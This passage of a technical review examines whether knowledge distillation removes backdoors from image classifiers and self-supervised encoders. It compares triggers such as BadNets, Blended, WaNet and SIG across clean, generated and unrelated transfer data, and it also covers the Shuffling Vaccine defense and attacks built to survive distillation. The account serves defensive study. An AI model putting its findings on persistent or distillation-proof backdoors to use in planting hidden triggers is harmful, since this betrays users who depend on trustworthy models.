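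The last column below gives the ASR of a student that ignores the trigger, calculated with the earlier formula (1 − a)/9. The formula assumes that the test leaves out target-class images. Hong and colleagues almost certainly left them out, because otherwise a student with 77% accuracy could hardly have an ASR of 0%.

| Trigger | Student accuracy | Student ASR | ASR from even errors |
|---|---|---|---|
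| BadNets, grid | 74.6% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| BadNets, square | 76.2% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Blended | 78.0% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Trojan square, 3×3 | 72.9% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Trojan square, 8×8 | 72.6% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Trojan watermark | 77.5% | 11.1% | 2.5% |
| Label-consistent | 69.4% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| SIG | 77.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Faint pattern (ℓ₂) | 77.2% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Few-pixel pattern (ℓ₀) | 79.2% | 3.7% | 2.3% |

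All ten teachers had an ASR above 94%, so distillation removed most of every backdoor. Seven of the students have an ASR close to or below the even-error figure. The other three, whose triggers are the square BadNets patch, the large Trojan square and the Trojan watermark, exceed it. The excess could again come from either a surviving backdoor or ordinary disruption by a conspicuous pattern.

The bigger problem is accuracy, which averaged 92.8% for the teachers and 75.5% for the students. This is probably because 10,000 photographs are too few to train a new network on CIFAR-10, even with soft labels. The students' small size doesn't explain the loss, because the same architecture reached 89% in one of Hong and colleagues' runs on generated images. The loss disappeared on GTSRB, an easier dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. There, a student distilled from a teacher with the BadNets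 grid trigger reached 89.8% accuracy, slightly above its teacher's 88.1%, with an ASR of 0.3%.

### Starting from a partly reset copy

Pang and colleagues kept the accuracy with even fewer images and no labels by starting from a copy of the suspect model instead of a new student. They reset part of the copy, then trained it for 100 epochs to match the original's soft labels on 2,500 images.

Pang and colleagues used ResNet-18 networks. They reset 1% of the weights in the early layers, rising in stages to 27% in the last two blocks, and 10% in the final classification layer. Because the deep blocks hold most of the weights, this resets about 20% of the network. They reset few weights in the early layers because resetting those layers destroyed the model's ability to separate the classes, while resetting deep layers preserved more of that ability and still weakened the link between trigger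 and target.

The exact schedule mattered little. Replacing the same 20% evenly across all layers gave a mean ASR of 3.87% and an accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 3.74% and 91.6% for the increasing schedule. Only the reverse schedule, which resets the early layers most, made a clear difference. It lowered the ASR to 2.1% but reduced accuracy by another five points.

Pang and colleagues tested six attacks, using 14 teachers per attack that varied in target label and random seed. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, the label-consistent attack, SIG, WaNet and the input-aware attack, which uses a small network to generate a different trigger for every image.

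They compared their method with six defenses that used 2,500 clean, labeled images. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on these images, and fine-pruning does the same after removing neurons that stay inactive on them. Mode connectivity repair looks for a better model on a path between two sets of weights. Adversarial neuron pruning removes the neurons that react most strongly to small disturbances. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes one copy of the model and trains the original to match that copy's internal activity. I-BAU searches for changes to the input that fool the model and trains it to resist them.

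| Defense | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | GTSRB ASR | GTSRB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.18% | 92.74% | 97.48% | 97.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.31% | 91.98% | 54.87% | 99.81% |
| Fine-pruning | 22.55% | 92.25% | 51.82% | 99.72% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 3.04% | 87.69% | 27.19% | 99.68% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.56% | 90.14% | 16.29% | 95.84% |
| Neural attention distillation | 11.26% | 91.82% | 31.83% | 99.83% |
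| I-BAU | 10.47% | 91.19% | 5.27% | 99.75% |
| Partial reset and distillation, no labels | 3.74% | 91.59% | 0.54% | 97.05% |

On CIFAR-10, the method removed most of the backdoors and lowered accuracy by 1.15 points. The two defenses with a lower ASR both lowered accuracy more.

The averages make the lead of Pang and colleagues' method look broader than it was. The label-consistent backdoor still had a 97.1% attack success rate after fine-tuning and 52.7% after neural attention distillation, but only 1.8% after their method. Without that attack, the CIFAR-10 averages would be 6.2% for fine-tuning, 3.0% for neural attention distillation and 4.1% for the partial reset. On ten ImageNet classes, with four attacks, fine-tuning reached 1.7% and the partial reset 2.4%. The lead on GTSRB is more solid, partly because Pang and colleagues tripled the strength of the SIG wave there and most of the labeled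 defenses could not remove it. Overall, the method did about as well as the good labeled defenses without needing labels.

It did worse under heavy poisoning. When 20% of the training images contained triggers instead of 10%, the student's BadNets ASR rose from 3.0% to 19.3%, while neural attention distillation reduced it to 1.6%. Pang and colleagues suggest that such a teacher is biased towards the target class in general and that the student learns this bias. If so, part of the 19.3% would also appear on images without the trigger.

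WaNet was the hardest backdoor to remove at the usual poisoning rate. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 after distillation rose from 9.86% to 16.67% when the number of clean images increased from 2,500 to 5,000. Fine-tuned versions of the same teachers labeled only 0.98% of the warped images as the target, so the warp alone can't explain these rates, and some of the backdoor must have remained.

Longer training may explain why more clean data raised the ASR instead of removing the backdoor. Doubling the images at a fixed number of epochs also doubles the training steps, and longer training had the same effect in the linear example. However, more data didn't always raise the ASR. On GTSRB, it raised the SIG ASR from 1.59% to 6.31% but reduced the WaNet ASR from 0.11% to 0.02%.

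When Pang and colleagues trained the student on hard labels, meaning only the teacher's top predictions, the mean ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.74% to 2.77% and accuracy fell by about a point. The improvement came from WaNet, whose ASR dropped from 9.86% to 3.16%, while the other five attacks moved by about half a point at most. Perhaps the soft labels on clean images carried traces of WaNet's warp. But hard labels also push the student further from its starting weights, which could disturb what remains of the original backdoor. Once a copied student has repaired the reset weights, its outputs nearly match the teacher's soft labels and its gradients become small, whereas hard labels keep pushing it towards full confidence.

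The student keeps about 80% of the backdoored model's weights, so it is not a new network. 2,500 images are enough because it can already do most of the task, and distillation only has to repair the damage from the reset. Hong and colleagues' new students had four times as many images and were 16 points less accurate, although they were also smaller networks of a different design. The ImageNet results suggest that WaNet may have reached the student through the copied weights, since the ResNet18 student there had an ASR of only 0.09%, but that student also had true labels and a different task.

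Keeping the weights carries another risk. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) studied models whose owners had planted a backdoor as proof of ownership. Fine-tuning weakened these backdoors, but further training on the original clean data, with no triggered images, brought them back, in some cases to 100%. This happened only where fine-tuning had not moved the weights far. A 20% reset may well move them far enough to prevent it, but Ngo and colleagues did not test one. A low ASR after distillation is therefore weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone in a copied student than in a fresh one, especially if the model will be trained further.

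### Watermarks and shared models

Owners who plant backdoors as watermarks want them to be hard to remove, so attempts to remove them are a useful independent test. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used much the same procedure to steal a model a year before Yoshida and Fujino proposed distillation as a defense. The attacker can only send images to the watermarked model and read its answers. The attacker collects unlabeled images from the same domain, labels them with the model's answers and trains a new network from random weights. In the paper's formal description, the model returns only a class, so this is distillation on hard labels.

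They split the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images evenly between the owner and the thief. They tried three watermarks: the word "TEST" at a fixed place in the image, a fixed pattern of noise, and a set of 100 abstract pictures with arbitrary labels. They counted a watermark as fully removed if the new model gave the owner's chosen labels no more than 10% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. They report that the thief fully removed all three watermarks while keeping accuracy close to the original model's.

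The abstract pictures share no pattern that a student could learn, so the owner's model has to memorize each picture with its chosen label. A student that never sees the pictures is unlikely to learn those pairs from ordinary digits or photographs.

Shafieinejad and colleagues also tried a version for a thief who has the model's weights. It takes a copy of the model, shrinks the weights with strong regularization until the watermark is gone, and then fine-tunes on images that the watermarked model has labeled. As with Pang and colleagues' method, starting from a copy saved training time and improved accuracy. But in this version, the experimenters decided when to stop training by measuring how much of the watermark remained. Neither a real thief nor a defender with a suspect model could do that, because they don't have the trigger.

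A related procedure is used in federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model by sending in updates computed on their own data. Sometimes the operator has to erase one participant's contribution. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes a method that first sanitizes the shared model, which lowers its performance. The sanitized model is then trained to mimic the old shared model's outputs on unlabeled data, which restores the lost performance. If the erased participant had planted a backdoor, the old model is a backdoored teacher. The student is a sanitized version of that teacher, so, like Pang and colleagues' students, it is not a new model.

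Researchers in this field plant backdoors to test erasure, because a trigger that still works shows that the erasure failed. *Federated Unlearning* (2022) compares the repaired model's response to the trigger with that of a fully retrained model. Its method does not use distillation, but this comparison is the control that the image-distillation studies lack.

### Encoders without class labels

An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other people can use to build classifiers. Developers often train encoders on collections of unlabeled web images too large to check by hand. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar et al., 2021) showed that an attacker can exploit this by pasting a trigger onto images of one category, such as Rottweilers. The encoder learns to associate the trigger with that category, and a classifier built on it then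 labels images containing the trigger as Rottweilers.

An encoder doesn't output class probabilities for a student to match, so Saha and colleagues compared each clean image with a random set of reference images and turned the similarities into a probability distribution. They trained the student to reproduce the teacher's distribution, again by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The experiments used 100 ImageNet classes and measured how many of the roughly 5,000 test images a classifier wrongly assigned to the target category, averaged over several runs.

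| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Wrongly assigned, clean images | Wrongly assigned, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 50.1% | 26.2 | 1,683.2 |
| Distilled on 25% of the data | 44.6% | 34.5 | 37.9 |
| Distilled on 10% | 38.3% | 40.5 | 44.8 |
| Distilled on 5% | 32.1% | 41.0 | 53.7 |

Most studies omit the count on clean images, which is a simple control. With 25% of the data, the trigger adds about three errors to the 35 that the student makes anyway, so almost none of the backdoor is left. With 5%, or about 6,500 images, the trigger adds 13 errors, still far fewer than the teacher's 1,683, but accuracy falls by 18 points. As with Hong and colleagues' students, the shortage of data reduced accuracy far more than it strengthened the backdoor.

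Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, compared different starting points for the student. They had only 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, which they used to fine-tune the backdoored encoder into a teacher. One student started as a copy of the original backdoored encoder, another started from random weights, and a third started from random weights but trained by itself on the clean images before distillation. All of them learned to match the teacher's internal attention maps at every layer, which exposed them to more of the teacher than its outputs. The figures below are averages over three tasks for BadEncoder, an attack that modifies a finished encoder.

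| Model | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored encoder | 99.17% | 75.92% |
| Teacher after fine-tuning | 21.60% | 68.03% |
| Student from backdoored weights | 27.50% | 69.54% |
| Student from random weights | 17.48% | 70.22% |
| Student with its own first training | 15.27% | 68.81% |

Most of the reduction in ASR came from fine-tuning, which lowered it to 21.6% before distillation began. Distillation into a fresh student lowered it by only four more points. The student that started from the backdoored weights ended with a higher ASR than its teacher, probably because of the backdoor in those weights. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that copied weights can carry a backdoor through distillation.

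The backdoor also doesn't account for all of the fresh student's 17.5% ASR. Han and colleagues' formula for ASR includes images that already belong to the target class, so an ASR of about 10% is normal on a task with ten equally common classes. The fresh student's 11.9% on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, is close to that. Its ASR on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, was 35%, which is probably too high to explain this way.

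Han and colleagues also tested three newer attacks on encoders. Distillation reduced the ASR from 44.1% to 9.7% for CTRL and from 76.7% to 11.4% for DRUPE, but only from 52.5% to 41.0% for BLTO. In BLTO, the attacker optimizes the trigger together with the encoder's feature space, and they think this mixes the trigger's features with those of ordinary images. Most of the other backdoors that researchers have distilled away use a patch, a wave or a warp that the attacker chose without distillation in mind. The experiments are good evidence that distilling on clean images removes backdoors of that kind, provided the user has enough images to train a fresh student or accepts the risk of keeping some of the old weights. They are much weaker evidence that it removes backdoors from an attacker who plans for distillation.

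## Experiments with generated and unrelated images

The ten CIFAR-10 teachers that Hong and colleagues distilled on clean photographs often passed on their backdoors when other images were used instead. Two of the substitutes were generated images, and the third was a set of patches cut from a single unrelated picture. Depending on the method, three to eight of the ten backdoors had an ASR above 90% in the student. The highest ASR with 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 photographs was 17.8%.

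### Three ways to distill without task data

Zero-shot knowledge transfer (ZSKT) needs no existing images. *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching* (Micaelli and Storkey, 2019) trains the student alongside a generator, a small network that turns random numbers into images. In each round, the generator takes one training step to increase the divergence KL(p‖q) between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q on the images it produces. The student then takes ten steps to reduce the divergence on the same images. The teacher and student now largely agree on these images, so the generator's next step moves it toward others on which they still disagree. After 80,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, a 16-layer student reached 83.7% accuracy.

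The images look like coarse textures at first and turn into fine, meaningless patterns after about a tenth of training. They are still useful because a network's outputs on meaningless inputs depend on what it has learned. In a preliminary test on MNIST, a simple student reached 90% accuracy by matching a teacher's outputs on random noise.

Fang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, instead try to reconstruct images like the ones the teacher trained on. In contrastive model inversion (CMI), the generator minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

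- The class loss is low when the teacher confidently assigns an image to a class chosen in advance.
- The statistics loss uses the teacher's batch normalization layers, which store the mean and variance of each internal channel over the training set. It is low when the generated images produce similar values.
- The disagreement loss rewards differences between teacher and student, as in ZSKT. In the version that Fang and colleagues propose, it applies only where both networks give the same top answer.
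- The contrastive loss is low when the new images are easy to tell apart from earlier ones, so the generator doesn't keep making the same picture.

CMI's images look much more like photographs than ZSKT's patterns and make better training data. With the same 40-layer teacher and 16-layer student, CMI reached 90.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The third method, from Asano and Saeed's *The Augmented Image Prior* (2021), cuts one large photograph, such as a busy city scene, into small patches and rotates, shears and recolors them. During training, it mixes pairs of patches, for example by pasting a rectangle from one into another (CutMix). A student that started from random weights and saw only these patches reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for one distilled on the full training set. Accuracy depended on the image used. A smaller student reached 93.3% with a picture full of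 animals, 88.2% with a Hubble telescope image and 69.3% with random noise.

### Why a search for disagreement can find the backdoor

The ZSKT generator searches for images on which the teacher's and student's predictions differ, and when only the teacher has the backdoor, they differ most on triggered images. Suppose the student has already learned the task. On a clean picture of a cat, the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 95% and the student gives it 85%, and both spread the rest evenly over the other nine classes. The divergence is about 0.05. If we add a trigger whose target label is "truck", the teacher gives "truck" 98%, while the student's prediction stays the same. The divergence rises to about 3.9, nearly 80 times as much.

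This contrast does not exist yet at the start of training. A student that gives every class 10% has a divergence of about 2.2 from any teacher answer that puts 98% on one class and spreads the rest evenly, whether a trigger or a real truck produced that answer. The backdoor stands out only after the student has learned most of the teacher's other behavior. As in the linear example, a longer run may therefore transfer a backdoor that a shorter run would not.

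Hong and colleagues make a similar argument and conclude that the generator has some chance of producing a pattern close to the trigger. They show that finding the backdoor would help the generator meet its training objective, but not that small gradient steps will lead it to the backdoor.

Adding a trigger may change an image much less than turning it into another class would. *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares the two by adding up the changes over all pixels and color channels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 3×3 patch changes a color image by at most 27. By the paper's estimate, the closest pair of CIFAR-10 classes, cats and dogs, are about 283 apart. The paper also concludes that unrestricted distillation on generated images passes on backdoors, because it makes the student follow the teacher over the entire input space. However, its students start as copies of the backdoored teacher,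 so they would have the backdoor even before distillation.

Micaelli and Storkey didn't test backdoors, but their experiments support the idea that the search reaches unusual parts of the input space. In a small example with three classes, they plotted the student's training points. The points mostly moved along the boundaries between the teacher's classes, but some also reached isolated pockets of one class inside another. A backdoor resembles such a pocket, although an image has thousands of dimensions in which to hide it.

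They also measured how closely students matched their teachers near these boundaries. They altered CIFAR-10 test images step by step to move the student's answer from one class to another, and compared the probabilities that teacher and student gave the new class. The average gap was 0.22 for the ZSKT student and 0.68 for a student distilled on real images, so the ZSKT student copied its teacher more faithfully on altered images even though it was trained without real images. A more faithful copy is helpful when the teacher is trustworthy, but it also reproduces more of the behavior that clean photographs don't reveal.

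CMI can lead to the backdoor in other ways. Its disagreement loss is switched off when the teacher answers "truck" and the student answers "cat", but its statistics loss may have a similar effect. Suppose an internal channel has a value of 0 on clean images and 10 on triggered ones, and that 10% of the teacher's training images contained the trigger. The batch normalization layer then stores a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. Generated images that leave the channel at 0 match neither number, so the loss pushes the generator to activate the channel in some of them. The class loss adds to this push when the chosen class is the target label, because a trigger easily produces a confident answer. Testing these plausible effects would require removing one loss at a time, but Hong and colleagues used Fang and colleagues' settings unchanged.

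### Ten backdoors under ZSKT

Hong and colleagues used WideResNets (WRNs) in their main experiment. A WRN's name gives its number of layers and a width factor. The teacher was a WRN-16-2 and the student was a WRN-16-1, which has the same depth and half the width. The last column repeats the ASR of the students distilled on 10,000 clean photographs.

| Trigger | ZSKT student accuracy | ZSKT student ASR | ASR with clean photographs |
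|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid | 71.9% | 96.9% | 4.3% |
| Trojan square, 3×3 | 80.9% | 96.8% | 1.7% |
| Trojan watermark | 82.7% | 93.9% | 11.1% |
| Blended | 77.0% | 74.4% | 4.3% |
| Trojan square, 8×8 | 80.5% | 57.2% | 17.8% |
| BadNets, square | 80.8% | 37.8% | 9.1% |
| Label-consistent | 76.8% | 17.5% | 2.1% |
| Few-pixel pattern (ℓ₀) | 72.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Faint pattern (ℓ₂) | 82.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
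| SIG | 77.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If a student at these accuracy levels ignored the trigger and spread its errors evenly, its ASR would be 2% to 3%. Only SIG and the faint pattern are below that. Three students were almost as thoroughly backdoored as their teachers.

The students trained on clean photographs are a control for the high figures. They have the same architecture and teachers, but the BadNets grid sends only 4.3% of images to the target label, so the grid isn't a universal adversarial perturbation that fools any network of this design. Training on generated patterns might still make a student unusually sensitive to small patches in general. A ZSKT student of a clean teacher would have settled this, but Hong and colleagues don't report one. General sensitivity is an unlikely explanation for an ASR of 97%, though, because it would have to send nearly every image to the attacker's chosen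 class.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern, because another table in the same paper gives 87.8% instead of 96.9% for what appears to be the same undefended BadNets student.

ZSKT's usual loss also has a second term, which makes the student match maps of where the teacher's internal layers are most active. These maps could have carried the backdoor even if the output probabilities had not. But for the GTSRB traffic signs, Hong and colleagues left this term out because it lowered accuracy. The teacher's outputs on generated images were still enough to transfer the backdoor, and the BadNets grid reached 99.5% in the student, compared with 0.3% after distillation on clean photographs.

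All the backdoors tested on GTSRB transferred, including types that failed on CIFAR-10. The paper offers two explanations. The signs in each class look much alike because they were photographed from almost the same angle, and recognizing them takes only simple features, which leaves more of the network free for the trigger. Backdoors also transferred with larger networks and images of faces. On PubFig, a dataset of public figures' photographs, a ResNet18 distilled from a ResNet34 reached 87.1% accuracy and an ASR of 88.6% for the Trojan watermark.

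### What changes the result

Hong and colleagues suggest that backdoors fail to transfer when the trigger is spread over the image instead of concentrated in one place. This may be because small patches are much closer to clean images than spread-out triggers are, as measured by Yan and colleagues' distances. At the strength Pang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the SIG wave changes an image by up to about 170 on the same scale, more than six times as much as a 3×3 patch.

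But the table doesn't fit this rule very well. Blended covers the whole image and can change it by more than 600 at a typical strength of 20%, yet it still reached an ASR of 74.4%. The Trojan watermark, which Hong and colleagues describe as a distributed trigger, reached 93.9%. The two BadNets patches are both local, but one reached 96.9% and the other only 37.8%. The second patch reached 95.9% with CMI, so its low ASR under ZSKT was due at least as much to the generator as to the trigger.

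The way the attacker plants the backdoor may also matter. SIG and the label-consistent attack, which use no false labels, had the two lowest ASRs in the teachers as well, at 97.3% and 94.3%. Perhaps these teachers learned a weaker link between the trigger and the target label. But that wouldn't explain the faint pattern, which had an ASR of 100% in the teacher and 0.3% in the student. With only one teacher per trigger, it's hard to tell whether the differences come from the triggers or from chance variation in training.

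Using a deeper teacher, a WRN-40-2 with about three times as many weights, cut the ASR of the BadNets grid in the ZSKT student from 96.9% to 4.6%. The student's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 84.2%, so the lower ASR wasn't due to the student learning too little. Distilling the same teacher on clean photographs gave an almost identical ASR of 4.7%.

The protection was only partial for the Trojan watermark, whose ASR fell from 93.9% to 54.5%. (The table labels this teacher as the shallower network, but the text and the teacher's accuracy indicate the deeper one.) Hong and colleagues think a deeper network may be better at passing on clean knowledge. The deeper teacher's trigger region may also have been harder for the generator to reach. Neither explanation would justify choosing ZSKT for a suspect model just because the model is deep, especially when its trigger is unknown.

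### Patches the teacher had no part in making

For the Trojan watermark, Hong and colleagues report results with all three methods.

| Transfer data | Student accuracy | Student ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean photographs | 77.5% | 11.1% |
| ZSKT images | 82.7% | 93.9% |
| CMI images | 89.1% | 99.0% |
| Patches from one picture | 82.3% | 100% |

CMI produced the most accurate student, but that student was also one of the most thoroughly backdoored. More natural-looking images improved the student's accuracy but did not make it safer.

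The patches are the most informative case because they had no added trigger and did not depend on the teacher. With ZSKT and CMI, the suspect teacher helps shape the student's inputs, so the generator may in effect recreate the trigger in them. With the patches, the ASR was still 100% for the Trojan watermark and 99.6% for the BadNets grid.

The identical-outputs argument applies here because the patches don't depend on the teacher. The backdoor must have come from differences between the backdoored teacher's answers and a clean teacher's, unless a clean teacher's student would also respond to these triggers almost every time. The method also works when the user can only query the teacher, so denying the student access to the teacher's weights and internal layers doesn't prevent the backdoor from transferring.

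Those differences could take two forms. The teacher might give many patches slightly different probabilities than a clean teacher would, as in the formula for the simplified student. Or some patches might happen to resemble the trigger, and the teacher would respond to them much as it does to triggered images.

Hong and colleagues looked for the second effect. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish a backdoored teacher's logits on 9,000 triggered test images from its logits on 10,000 clean ones, then applied it to the teacher's logits on the patches. The classifier labeled three to four times as many patches "triggered" for the Trojan watermark teacher as for the teacher with the few-pixel pattern, whose backdoor does not transfer.

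This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only two teachers. A teacher that assigned many unfamiliar patches to the target class for reasons unrelated to a backdoor could score just as high. The same test showed no clear pattern for generated images, and Hong and colleagues leave that case open.

They also propose that generated and unrelated images fall between the teacher's classes, where its confidence is low and the neurons behind the backdoor have more influence. This may be true of the patches, but it fits ZSKT less well. In Micaelli and Storkey's experiments, the teacher was usually confident about generated images, giving its top class an average probability of about 80%, while the student's average was about 30%.

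The mixing step may also create patterns that resemble a trigger. Hong and colleagues applied CutMix to every patch, with a setting that often makes the pasted rectangle very small or very large. A small rectangle with sharp edges somewhat resembles a BadNets square. They suggest that image augmentation can produce patterns similar to the Trojan watermark, which looks rather like random noise, but is less likely to produce the BadNets grid. The nearly equal ASRs without a defense give little support to that distinction. A run without CutMix would show whether the rectangles matter.

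The students trained until they converged, which took 170 epochs on clean photographs and 500 on patches. Both sets contained 10,000 images, so the patch students had about three times as much training. This longer training might explain part of the difference in results, as in the linear example. But extra training can pass on the backdoor only if the trigger affects the teacher's answers on the transfer images.

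### Unrelated photographs and partly reset students

Pang and colleagues also tried unrelated images and found much milder results. They used the same CIFAR-10 teachers and partly reset students as in their experiments with clean data, but replaced the clean images with three other sets: 2,500 traffic signs from GTSRB, 2,500 photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, and a set they call Tiny-ImageNet++, which has 20,000 photographs spread evenly over a thousand ImageNet classes. The table lists attack success rates, with average accuracy in the last row.

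| Attack | Clean CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.00% | 11.30% | 4.47% | 3.03% |
| Blended | 4.90% | 6.68% | 61.75% | 11.87% |
| Input-aware | 1.96% | 1.62% | 1.52% | 1.52% |
| Label-consistent | 1.81% | 3.49% | 1.95% | 1.46% |
| SIG | 0.91% | 0.98% | 14.58% | 17.79% |
| WaNet | 9.86% | 83.89% | 7.62% | 22.60% |
| Mean ASR | 3.74% | 17.99% | 15.32% | 9.71% |
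| Mean accuracy | 91.59% | 82.59% | 91.06% | 91.99% |

The results vary widely between backdoors. The traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet each worked against most of the backdoors but failed badly against one, WaNet for the signs and Blended for Tiny-ImageNet. Without those failures, the mean would be 4.8% for the signs and 6.0% for Tiny-ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet++ had no failure that large, but it left an ASR of 22.6% for WaNet and 17.8% for SIG. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which set is safe. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor either, since the student with a 61.75% ASR for Blended still classified 92.9% of clean images correctly.

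The simplest explanation is that some of the images happen to resemble the triggers. Pang and colleagues' Blended trigger is faint random noise, and they suggest that some photographs from the internet contain similar noise. They also suspect that the plain circles and triangles of traffic signs activate the backdoor that WaNet's warp normally triggers. Both ideas are reasonable but need a further check. If the traffic signs activate the WaNet backdoor, the backdoored teacher should assign them to the target label more often than a clean teacher does, but Pang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

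The results with hard labels give some indirect evidence of how the backdoor transferred. When the student trained on Tiny-ImageNet with only the teacher's top answers, the mean ASR rose slightly, from 15.3% to 16.5%, and the Blended ASR rose from 61.8% to 69.5%. If the backdoor had transferred mainly through small differences in the soft labels, hard labels should have reduced the ASR. Either the backdoor was already affecting the teacher's top answers on these photographs, or it remained in the weights that the student had copied. WaNet's ASR fell from 7.6% to 4.6%, as it had with clean images.

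As Pang and colleagues increased the number of images from 500 to 5,000, accuracy rose and ASR fell in most cases. For Blended, SIG and WaNet, however, ASR rose as they added photographs from either Tiny-ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet++. They attribute this rise to the extra chances of accidental resemblance, but the extra training steps could also have caused it, as they could with clean images.

Greater variety in the images seems to lower the ASR. Tiny-ImageNet++ is larger as well as more diverse, so its lower mean ASR could be due to either difference. In another experiment, Pang and colleagues kept the total at 2,000 images and changed only the number of classes they came from. The ASR tended to fall as the number of classes rose, while accuracy barely changed. Variety is also the more likely reason that Blended's ASR fell from 61.75% to 11.87%, since adding more images from the same source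 raised it. A diverse set may contain more photographs that resemble those in the teacher's task, and any one kind of accidental pattern makes up a smaller share of it.

### How much the partial reset explains

The two groups got very different results with similar triggers. A BadNets patch had an ASR of 99.6% in Hong and colleagues' student, which trained on image patches, and 4.5% in Pang and colleagues' student, which trained on Tiny-ImageNet. The first student started from random weights, while the second kept about 80% of the teacher's weights. This seems surprising, because copied weights ought to preserve the backdoor.

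However, the reset can help in two ways. First, it may damage the backdoor before distillation begins. Pang and colleagues plotted a BadNets teacher's internal features for clean and triggered images. Before the reset, the triggered images formed their own groups, far from the clean ones. Resetting the same share of weights in every layer broke the link between the trigger and the target label, but it also mixed the clean classes together. The plots don't include an ASR for the reset model, so we can't tell from them how much of the backdoor was left for distillation to remove.

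The reset also leaves the student much less to learn. Pang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on 2,500 images, or 250,000 image presentations. Hong and colleagues trained their patch students for 500 epochs on 10,000 patches, or 5 million presentations. A copied student can recover the task and stop before it learns much about how the teacher treats unusual inputs, while a fresh student has to learn everything from the teacher's answers to such inputs.

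The same 80% of the weights may have caused the failures. Traffic signs look very different from CIFAR-10 pictures, so training on them might barely change the weights behind WaNet's response. The 83.89% would then reflect a backdoor that survived in the copied weights, rather than one transferred through the signs. The drop in accuracy to 84.1% for that attack could mean that the student received little useful training on its own task, but it is equally consistent with a teacher that responded to the signs as it would to warped images and trained the student to do the same.

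Pang and colleagues' milder results are therefore weak evidence that unrelated photographs are safe for a fresh student. The two studies also differ in architecture, trigger details and images, since whole photographs are more varied than pieces of one picture. Using the same teachers to train a fresh student on Tiny-ImageNet and a partly reset one on the patches would separate the effect of the starting point from that of the data. Asano and Saeed's accuracy figures suggest the fresh student could learn the task well enough for a fair test.

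### Newer synthetic images

Image generators have improved greatly since these methods appeared. Diffusion models produce realistic pictures by gradually removing noise, but there seem to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 in which a student learned from an ordinary backdoored teacher on pictures made this way. Lee and colleagues distilled on synthetic OpenGL images in 2026, but only to test their own attack, which they had designed to survive distillation.

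*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) starts with a clean teacher and poisons the transfer images instead. The attacker adds a trigger to images and manipulates them so that the clean teacher gives them the target label, and the student learns to associate the trigger with that label. A user who downloads a ready-made synthetic dataset must therefore trust both the dataset's maker and the teacher's.

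The effect of diffusion images on an ordinary backdoor probably depends on whether the suspect teacher helps generate them. *Towards Effective Data-Free Knowledge Distillation via Diverse Diffusion Augmentation* (2024) first reconstructs images from the teacher, using a class loss and batch normalization statistics as CMI does, and then uses a diffusion model to make them more varied. If the first stage reproduces something like the trigger, the second could preserve or remove it. A diffusion model that works from class names alone would avoid this problem and might produce images close to the teacher's real task, where distillation has worked best. These images could still resemble a trigger by accident, as the patches and internet photographs may have.

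## Experiments that filter the inputs or repair the student

If a backdoor reaches the student through images that affect the teacher the way triggered images do, suppressing those images should prevent the student from learning the backdoor. Hong and colleagues tested this with a defense called Anti-Backdoor Data-Free Knowledge Distillation (ABD). One part, the Shuffling Vaccine, suppresses suspicious images during distillation. The other, Self-Retrospection, tries to remove any backdoor the student has already learned. Neither requires clean data or knowledge of the trigger.

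### The Shuffling Vaccine

A clean picture of a cat activates many channels in a network's deep layers, and the answer depends on their combination. A trigger tends to activate only a few channels, but very strongly. To exploit this difference, Hong and colleagues copy the teacher and randomly reorder the channels in the last five convolutional layers of the copy. This ruins most clean predictions, but a prediction that depends on a few strong channels has a better chance of surviving. The score of an image x is

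S(x) = log KL(p̃‖p)

where p holds the teacher's probabilities and p̃ those of the shuffled copy. A low score means that shuffling hardly changed the answer, which makes the image suspicious.

Suppose the teacher assigns a 95% probability to "cat" on a clean image, while the shuffled copy assigns 10% to each of the ten classes. The divergence is about 2.4 and the score is 0.9. On a triggered image, the teacher assigns 98% to "truck" and the copy still assigns it 90%. If both spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, the divergence is about 0.08 and the score is −2.5. In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, a random triggered image scored lower than a random clean one 98.4% of the time.

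With ZSKT and CMI, the defense changes what the generator tries to produce. The generator now maximizes

KL(p‖q) + α · φ · KL(p‖p̃)

where q holds the student's probabilities, α is a weight, and φ is 1 if the teacher and the shuffled copy give the same top answer and 0 otherwise. If an image's top answer survives shuffling, the new term pushes the generator to change the image. Once the two answers differ, the term switches off. Hong and colleagues combine three shuffled copies because any one shuffle may miss the backdoor.

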